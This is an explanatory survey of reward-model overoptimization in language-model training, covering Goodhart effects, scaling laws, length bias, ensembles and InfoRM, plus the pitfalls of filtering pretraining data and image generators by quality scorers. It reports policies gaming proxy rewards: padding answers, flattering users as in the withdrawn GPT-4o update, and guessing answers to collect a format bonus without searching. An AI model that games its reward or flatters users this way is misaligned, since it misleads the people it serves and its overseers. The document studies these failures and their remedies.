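Random error makes the score overstate quality by a factor of two, but more selection still gives better responses. With the rare flaw, quality has stopped rising by n = 100. At n = 1,000, 63% of the selected responses have the flaw, and the selected responses are on average worse than a response picked at random. Yet the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.2 percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly detect it.

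Gao and colleagues relate these two effects to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the effect of random error regressional Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

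Reinforcement learning reaches such responses more easily than best-of-n does. Best-of-n can only return a response sampled from the reference model. In reinforcement learning, each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a flaw that starts in one response out of 1,000 can become common, and later updates can exaggerate it.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each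 proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gain rises at first, and β how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

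The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to zero KL divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data clearly improved the results, but making four passes over the same data instead of one did not.

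The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, didn't over-optimise sooner than the smaller one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although it gained less because it started out better. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL divergence doesn't measure optimisation equally well for both methods.

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If people choose answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also score such answers highly, so its score will not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating their results to policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

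### What later work confirmed and revised

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured these methods' success by GPT-4's judgements and found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

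Besides a rise followed by a fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other patterns for methods such as best-of-n: the true reward can keep improving, decline from the start, or decline first and improve later. A developer can't tell from the proxy score alone which pattern is occurring. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) makes a related point about win rates. As n grows, the reward model almost always scores the response that best-of-n selects above an unselected one, while the selected response's shortfall in true reward can keep growing.

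Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K and M comparisons to learn from can then gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

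where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit without more data. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. On either of the two close fits, returns from extra data diminish quickly. For example, √log M rises by only 40% when M grows from 600 to 300,000.

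The theory is less useful for choosing a stopping point, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit on K is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. The proof also can't explain why quality falls, because the scorer it uses for the achievable gain makes the best possible estimate from the comparisons, and optimising that scorer harder never lowers the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

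### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues showed in 2024 that the chosen responses in preference datasets include too many long ones, so a reward model can learn to treat length as quality. Chang and colleagues still found this imbalance when they measured three public datasets while preparing Rufus-Air, Amazon's training recipe.

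| Dataset | Average length of chosen responses (tokens) | Average length of rejected responses (tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | +69% |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | +18% |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | +8% |

Some of the difference is probably legitimate, since a fuller answer is often better. Gao and colleagues describe how the error can still arise if informative answers are both better and longer. Length then predicts quality in the data, but a policy can add length without adding information.

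*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Average response length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's own method, which rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length, raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses of 1,178 tokens. Its gains matched or exceeded those of ordinary GRPO, so most of the added length was unnecessary for the improvement.

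Correcting the reward model itself is harder. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work from 2025 in which two corrections, balancing the lengths in the data and giving the model a separate output for length, weakened the link between length and score. Both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. The paper mainly argues that a reward model relies on several correlated features, so correcting for one can lead the policy to exploit another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in reward models that developers had already trained to have no length bias.

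In the experiments on direct alignment, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect on a policy. Suppose that when a user is wrong, labellers choose the response that agrees with the user 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores agreement 0.20 points higher. If the reference model agrees half the time, the RLHF solution at τ = 0.1 agrees 88% of the time, because dividing 0.20 by 0.1 turns odds of 1.2 to 1 into odds of 7.4 to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also describes how bias in the comparisons affects the learned reward and then the policy. It proposes using the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result that agrees with users no more than the model did before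 training.

OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, and withdrew the update within days, after users complained of flattery. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on sycophancy*, describes a model that also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

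The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

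Thumbs-up ratings come from the person the answer may flatter, before that person has acted on it. InstructGPT's labellers at least judged answers to other people's questions. More feedback from users would not have corrected the error if those users rewarded flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, automated evaluations missed the problem and some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests. An A/B test gives two versions to different groups of users, and OpenAI judged the outcome partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The policy had been trained to earn those ratings, so a good result was weak evidence that its answers had improved.

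### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on preference data. *RewardBench 2* tested how well this works. It contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most items have one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Most of the prompts come from previously unreleased real conversations, and QuRater was one of the tools used to sort them. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

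A reward model's accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was a good predictor of its success at best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* tested this by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks of maths, code, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the average result of its choices was 0.87.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy was a much weaker guide. The team trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO and 17 different reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on *RewardBench 2* all led to policy scores of roughly 60. Some reward models with high scores hardly helped. These had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, or had learned from different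 prompts than the ones used in PPO. The team advises developers to apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model with the highest score.

In the best-of-16 test, every reward model scored the same fixed set of ordinary responses, much as in the benchmark, while PPO changes the responses as it goes. The size of the score differences also matters in PPO. *RewardBench 2* cites a finding that the spread of scores across a policy's own responses affects training, because the policy has little to learn from if the reward model scores them all nearly alike, even when it ranks them correctly.

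In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found cases in creative writing where the more accurate judge was the worse one to train against. They used a 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit, and trained smaller judges on its choices between pairs of stories. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better story, while "answer-only" judges just named it. Policies then wrote new stories and trained on the judges' choices between them.

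The thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But policies trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained by thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

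A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy, even within a single training run. One thinking judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. A judge's size was a more reliable advantage. The best answer-only judge for training a 4-billion-parameter policy had 14 billion parameters.

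These results depend heavily on the gold model, which is an answer-only judge from the same model family and may share the smaller answer-only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the policies' best outputs, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, nearly an even split. In one setting, the best answer-only policy received high gold ratings even though 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

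### Rufus-Air's last stage

Rufus-Air is a current example of training with a reward that the team doesn't fully trust. Its final stage uses GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model that averages 78.4% on *RewardBench 2*. The model scores 96.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic but only 50.0% on precise instructions, such as a ban on a certain letter. This fits the team's decision to leave instruction-following prompts out of this stage.

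The choice of prompts mattered even though the policy never trained on the responses that came with them. Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF clearly damaged other abilities, mainly coding and instruction following. The team then removed every example whose recorded responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, which cut the set from 112,052 prompts to 75,815. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model scored the answers inconsistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team gives no figures for these failed runs, so the size of the damage is unclear.

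Answers had already grown longer in the earlier stages, including those with checkable rewards, without becoming correspondingly more useful. The last stage therefore lowers the score of overlong responses in proportion to their length, but only if the raw score is positive. This condition is questionable because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Under this reward model, chosen responses averaged −4.2 in HH-RLHF and 17.1 in Arena Human Preference. Two equally padded answers could be treated differently just because their prompts have different zero points.

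With the filtered prompts and the length penalty, the stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. Creative writing improved more but remained behind GLM-4.5-Air, another model built from the same base, at 53.0% to 60.3%. A language model judged all these comparisons, and it may have missed faults that it shares with the reward model.

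### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had no advantage over stopping early in their experiments. When the policy had moved the same distance from its starting point, the penalty produced a higher proxy score but no measurable gain in the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Too strong a constraint can also prevent real improvement. Raychev and colleagues varied β, which sets how strongly their training method keeps a policy near its reference model. The weakest constraint they tried, β = 0.002, gave a peak gold rating of 1,122, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. Weakening it further might eventually have done harm, but their experiment didn't reach that point.

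With both methods, the proxy score keeps rising past the peak. To recognise the peak, developers need fresh human judgements or some other measure that the policy hasn't trained against. OpenAI's experience shows how easily a test can share the reward's flaw.

### Ensembles and InfoRM

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If four models make independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. In the example at the start of this section, this would raise the average quality of the best of 16 responses from 1.25 to 1.58. A more cautious method takes the lowest of the four scores, so a response needs a high score from every model. Neither method helps if all the models share an error, which is likely when they learn from the same comparisons. If they all overrate the same rare flaw, the ensemble would still return a flawed response 63%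 of the time at n = 1,000.

InfoRM, the method of Miao and colleagues, tries to stop a reward model from learning irrelevant features. Its network converts each prompt and response into a short list of numbers with some random noise, and computes the score from that list alone. Training minimises

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + β · (KL divergence of both lists from a fixed normal distribution)

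The second term penalizes the network for the information it keeps, so the network tends to drop features that don't help to predict people's choices.

In this compressed representation, over-optimised responses were far from the reference model's responses. The IBL penalty, added during reinforcement learning, therefore grows with a response's distance from the average of the reference responses, relative to how much those normally vary in each direction. The share of responses that are statistical outliers can also serve as a warning to stop training.

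The experiments used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama2-7B, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the response from a policy trained with InfoRM and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness prompts: wins–losses | Harmlessness prompts: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.5%–13.9% | 63.6%–7.6% |
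| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 64.4%–9.9% | 34.9%–28.4% |
| Ensemble, average score | 49.2%–15.3% | 54.3%–11.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 44.0%–17.7% | 49.1%–16.3% |

InfoRM beats the ensembles by less than it beats the ordinary reward model, which suggests that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty made the ordinary model far more competitive on harmlessness prompts, where over-optimisation was worst, but less competitive on helpfulness prompts. This fits the idea that a constraint does more good than harm only where the reward is unreliable.

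On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone sometimes lost to the ordinary model with a KL penalty, by 29.7% to 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and narrowly with Llama3-8B. Adding the IBL penalty turned both losses into wins. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that policies trained with InfoRM alone still deteriorated on these prompts late in training.

Where the InfoRM experiments had no gold score, they used GPT-4 both to compare responses and to identify over-optimised ones from a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution and verbosity. GPT-4 could have missed unfamiliar kinds of failure. InfoRM also can't distinguish features that make a response better from those that merely correlate with quality. If the responses people choose are consistently longer, length helps predict their choices, so training favours keeping information about length.

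### Fresh preference data

Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses brings its data back into line with what the policy writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single round would peak, one round gains βd and k rounds would gain βd(1 + log k), so four rounds would gain 2.4 times as much as one. This is an extrapolation that they did not test. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it relies on the formula at short distances, where the formula is least accurate.

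New data mainly corrects the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. In this analysis, it doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random error in the reward model. It also doesn't correct preferences that people really express, such as a liking for flattery or long responses.

### Checkable rewards and rubrics

Where a program can verify the result, a policy has less to exploit, but the program may check the wrong thing. When training Rufus-Air to search the web, Chang and colleagues at first gave a small bonus for putting a final answer in the required format. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed it. They then required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could earn a positive reward. A policy can still satisfy this rule by running two pointless searches and answering from memory, so the team inspects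 the records for such cases.

A rubric's explicit criteria make it easier to see what earns the reward. In Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, training with a judge that used a rubric raised the score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar constraints, by 14.0 points. The team saw no serious exploitation, which it attributes to the task being narrow and close to what the model could already do.

Broader rubrics can bring back the length problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study of GRPO with rubrics, in which criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer responses satisfied more of these criteria, and the policy's responses grew longer. Criteria that reward avoiding a fault showed no link with length. Giving them more weight might reduce the incentive to pad, but a very short answer can also avoid most faults because it contains little.

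## What goes wrong when a quality scorer is the target

Selecting documents strictly by a quality scorer can go wrong because it keeps documents that the scorer overrates and discards whole kinds of text that score low. This can happen even though no policy is learning to write text that exploits the scorer's errors.

Wettig and colleagues tested this by training language models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 30 billion of the corpus's 260 billion tokens. For each of QuRater's four criteria, they either took only the top-rated documents or sampled in proportion to exp(s/τ).

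The evaluation covered accuracy on ten tasks, spanning reading comprehension, common sense and world knowledge, and perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 9 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 9 equally likely ones, so lower is better. A random sample gave a perplexity of 8.96 and an average accuracy of 44.9%.

| Criterion | Perplexity, top-rated only | Perplexity, τ = 2 | Task average, top-rated only | Task average, τ = 2 |
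|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

When documents were rated for educational value, selecting the top-rated ones and sampling at τ = 2 both raised the task average to 46.7. However, training on the top-rated documents made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. It also raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 57.5 to 66.6, while three other tasks got worse. Sampling improved all ten tasks, though some of the gains are too small to mean much. On MMLU, for example, accuracy rose from 25.7 to 27.1, where guessing gives 25.

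The ratings contain useful information, since training on the documents rated lowest for educational value gave an average of only 40.3. Two older selection methods did worse than random sampling. One picked text that resembled Wikipedia or books, and the other chose documents by how well an existing language model could predict them.

A model trained on 45 billion random tokens, 50% more, reached 46.8 on the tasks and a perplexity of 8.46. Selecting text by educational value therefore improved task scores about as much as training on 50% more random text, but it didn't do the same for perplexity. Rating the corpus took 520 GPU hours, while training on 30 billion tokens took 200. For a single model of this size, training longer on random text would have taken less compute. The ratings are worthwhile when many models share them or when one model is much larger.

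### Why good documents can make a poor collection

A quality scorer rates each document on its own, but how much a document adds to training depends on the rest of the training data. A model learns much less from the hundredth explanation of photosynthesis than from the first.

Suppose a dataset has room for 100 pages, biology pages score 2, and repair guides score 1. Choosing 100 biology pages gives the highest total score. But suppose the benefit from each subject is its score times the square root of its number of pages, so each additional page adds less. Then 100 biology pages give a benefit of 20, but the best mix, 80 biology pages and 20 repair guides, gives 22.4. If both kinds of page were equally common in the corpus, sampling at τ = 0.72 would produce this mix.

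The best documents also depend on what people will use the model for. Selecting the documents that require the most expertise lowered accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, from 68.6 to 57.8. Sampling more heavily from documents that require little expertise raised it to 69.6. A quality scorer can't adjust its scores for the model's intended use or for a user's request.

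The worst failure was on Wikipedia, where selecting the documents that scored highest for facts and trivia raised perplexity from 9.46 to 32.15. This happened even though encyclopedic text scores well on this criterion and Wikipedia kept its full share of the training data. Selecting the documents with the fewest facts raised perplexity only to 11.48.

Language is the likely explanation. The corpus includes Wikipedia articles in many languages, but QuRater's training comparisons covered only the English ones. Its ratings are biased towards English, despite an instruction in the judge's prompt to ignore language. A strict selection would then be mostly English articles, and a model trained on it would have little chance to learn to predict Polish or Catalan ones.

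Two other observations fit this explanation. Choosing text that resembled English Wikipedia also raised perplexity on the multilingual articles, to 18.26. Wettig and colleagues also print random Wikipedia extracts at several rating levels. For both writing style and facts, the extract at the 95th percentile is in English, and the three at lower percentiles are in other languages. With sampling at τ = 2, which leaves room for lower-rated articles, perplexity on Wikipedia was 9.61.

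### Shortcuts and social biases

Some pages rated highly for educational value are about schools or universities but don't teach anything. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix this. FineWeb-Edu's scorer learned from ratings by a stronger judge with a more detailed prompt, but later work found that style affects its scores too.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's scorer and two similar ones from Nvidia. On a 0-to-5 scale, the average from FineWeb-Edu's scorer rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two averages rose slightly more. Depending on the scorer, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from 2 or less to passing the usual threshold of 3.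 The average score rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

A clearer layout can make a page more educational, so part of the increase may be justified. But the scores from Llama 3.1 70B, the judge behind the scorer, also appear too high. On 100 documents, human annotators following the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed the most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages. They also warn that someone who wanted to influence language models could reformat pages to pass such a filter.

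Wettig and colleagues looked for social biases using AboutMe, a dataset of web pages on which people and organisations describe themselves. They selected 10% of the pages by each criterion and checked what share of each group's pages remained. A group that the selection neither favours nor disfavours would keep 10%.

| Group | Criterion | Kept at τ = 2 | Kept when taking only the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
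| Postdoctoral fellows | Required expertise | 22% | 66% |
| Research and universities | Facts and trivia | 16% | 39% |
| Southern Europe | Writing style | 12% | 20% |
| Southern Asia | Writing style | 8% | 5% |
| Online shops | Educational value | 7% | 2% |
| Bands | Educational value | 6% | 1% |
| Manicurists | Facts and trivia | 6% | 1% |

Some of these differences follow from the criteria, since a researcher's page probably requires more expertise than a band's. The differences still affect whose writing a model learns from. Selecting by facts or expertise removed many pages by people in conventionally female roles, such as manicurists, quilters and women who describe themselves as "mommy". Selecting by writing style removed pages by YouTubers and hackers, possibly because informal internet language gets lower ratings.

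At τ = 2, the selection was slightly more balanced than the selections earlier researchers had measured for other filters. Wettig and colleagues didn't test how the imbalances affect the trained models. They recommend combining the ratings with manual curation of certain languages and topics.

### How strict a filter should be

Developers used strict filters before QuRating. To build GPT-3's training data, OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of the web text it started with, using a classifier that compared pages with a collection considered good. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested whether stricter filtering of this kind always helps.

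Gao's classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Six versions of the filter discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of text from each version. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. On almost every task, a less strict filter did better than the strictest one. A shortage of data couldn't explain these results, because every model got the same amount of text.

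To find out why, Gao used additional classifiers to estimate how much of the remaining text resembled books or medical abstracts. If the filter had measured quality in general, both shares should have grown as it got stricter. Instead, the share of book-like text stayed about the same until the filter discarded around 60% of documents, then fell sharply, and the share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. The filter was selecting text that resembled its reference collection, and other good text resembled that collection less.

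Gao attributed the decline to random error in the scores (regressional Goodhart), but random error usually doesn't make results worse as selection gets stricter. The loss of particular kinds of text is a systematic error and explains the decline better.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined the same kind of classifier in more detail. If it is trained on equal numbers of pages from a good collection and from the web, an ideal classifier gives the score

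s(y) = p_good(y) / [p_good(y) + p_web(y)]

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of the text in each collection. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio p_good / p_web. Suppose essays make up 10% of the good collection and 5% of the web, while worked exam questions make up 2% and 0.1%. The ratio is 2 for essays and 20 for exam questions. A strict filter keeps the exam questions and discards the essays, although the good collection contains five times as many essays.

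The team trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered with varying strictness. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for several of the good collections, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting text from that same collection, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. When the team divided one good collection into ten groups by score, stricter filtering improved prediction of the highest-scoring group and sharply worsened prediction of the lowest-scoring group.

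This can help on benchmarks, because the top group in the good collection most resembles the benchmark questions. In one experiment, the team used a large filtered dataset as the good collection and filtered again. A model trained on the result reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the good collection.

Nait Saada and colleagues advise using filters to remove bad text rather than to pick out a tiny "golden" subset. Their benchmark results don't fully support this advice, since accuracy mostly kept rising as the filter got stricter. The stronger reason for it is that small selections lose variety. QuRater was trained on comparisons on stated criteria, so the formula for classifiers doesn't describe its scores. Selecting strictly with it still had a similar effect, improving results on some benchmarks but worsening prediction of other text.

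### Whether the findings hold at larger scale

Wettig and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to larger models. In later experiments with other scorers, filtering helped models almost ten times as large. Those experiments also suggest that the advantage of filtering shrinks, and may eventually disappear, when a developer has plenty of compute but not enough text.

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset with one pass over the original dataset, which was ten times larger. The ten passes gave better results on 22 tasks, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

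This required stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overfitting. For the largest model, doubling the penalty raised the benchmark score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, still below the 0.550 that one pass over enough fresh text of the same quality would have given. Fang and colleagues expect the larger dataset to give better results if text is much scarcer than compute and developers can repeat that dataset too.

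They also found that taking only the top documents can work well. From a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, they selected 138 billion to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on the highest-ranked documents gave an average score of 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random sample. This seems to conflict with QuRating's results, but every document in the dataset had already passed a strict filter, and the tasks may not reveal a loss of coverage. When the team had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, the best results came from a softer method that repeated better documents more often.

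Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when compute is no constraint. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text until repetition stopped helping or they reached their compute limit.

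At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text were worse at predicting three collections of cleaner text, including FineWeb-Edu, than models trained on four of the five filtered versions, and they showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text beat those trained on all five filtered versions after enough training. Only 28% of the sample passed the English filter, yet the rest of the text helped the larger models predict English.

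Mohri and colleagues added web documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them, perhaps because a shuffled document still shows which words occur together. The shuffled documents did make the model worse at predicting the first word of a text. The researchers expect false statements in otherwise normal text to do real harm, but in a small check of Common Crawl, over ten times as many documents supported correct answers to exam questions as contradicted them.

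The larger the collection, the more computation it takes before training on unfiltered text gives better results than training on filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text became better than the output of one of the filters after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. The team extrapolates to the 240 trillion tokens of its full Common Crawl collection and estimates that training without a filter would become better at around 10³⁰ computing operations. This is about 2,000 times the largest training run the team cites and ten times a forecast for 2030, so current developers still have good reason to filter.

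The extrapolation is large, from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion. In the smallest experiment, the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model can easily overfit. The experiments compared keeping text with discarding it, but didn't test sampling by quality, which keeps some low-rated documents, or repeating better documents more often.

Results can also depend on the language. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) tested two kinds of classifier on French.

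 A classifier based on FineWeb-Edu's idea of textbook quality gave no improvement over unfiltered data, while one based on DCLM's examples did better.

### Generating images for an aesthetic score

A scorer that leaves out the prompt is riskier when it rewards new output. In image generation, for example, the prompt is a caption, and an aesthetic scorer rates the picture without it. Suppose 5% of a generator's pictures are paintings under one caption and 20% under another, and paintings score 2 points higher than photographs. In the RLHF solution at τ = 0.5, those shares rise to 74% and 93%. At τ = 0.25, both exceed 99%, so nearly every picture is a painting under either caption.

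DDPO, a method that Kevin Black and colleagues published in 2023, applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. One reward was an aesthetic scorer fitted to people's ratings of images, and training on it turned natural-looking pictures of animals into stylised artwork. Training on another reward, for pictures that are hard to compress, eventually produced meaningless noise.

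DDPO also used a reward that depended on the caption. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the caption. This encouraged the generator to draw what the user had asked for, but the generator could still exploit the describing model's errors. When captions specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture.

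Similar problems occur in image restoration, which removes blur, haze or noise from photographs. Clean originals are often unavailable, so one network restores the photographs and a second network learns from the results. In *QualiTeacher*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that scorers that look only at the restored picture can rate overly smooth pictures highly. Training the second network only on high-scoring pictures then teaches it to blur.

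Their method keeps nearly all the pictures and gives the second network each one's score as an extra input, much as quality labels do for text. A user can then request a high score. The score combines three scorers, and the method drops pictures on which they disagree too much. Further training rewards the network for producing higher-scoring pictures when the requested score is higher. This again creates an incentive to exploit the scorers, so the method adds a loss that requires the improvement to be consistent across parts of the picture.

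Xiao and colleagues report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks. But researchers in this field often evaluate pictures with the same type of scorer used as the training target, so a higher score could partly reflect the network having learned to exploit the scorer.

For text, Garrod and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, using their educational scores and a score for the answer's structure as rewards. A language model that compared the answers preferred the trained model's to the original's, for both teaching quality and following instructions. Training with a scorer that leaves out the request therefore didn't ruin this model. But the structure reward may have helped, so the result doesn't show that the educational scores would be safe alone or under stronger optimisation.

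### Remedies for quality scorers

Softer selection has the best evidence. For all four criteria in QuRating's experiments, sampling documents at a temperature of τ = 2 gave lower perplexity than taking the top-scoring documents, and an equal or better task average. The best temperature may differ for other corpora, since it depends on how widely the scores vary and how much of the text a developer needs.

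A related approach, useful when text is scarce, is to repeat better documents more often. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, compared this with ordinary filtering, in which every document that passes appears equally often. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, it outperformed filtering at every level of repetition tested. This agrees with what Fang and colleagues found when they had little text to choose from.

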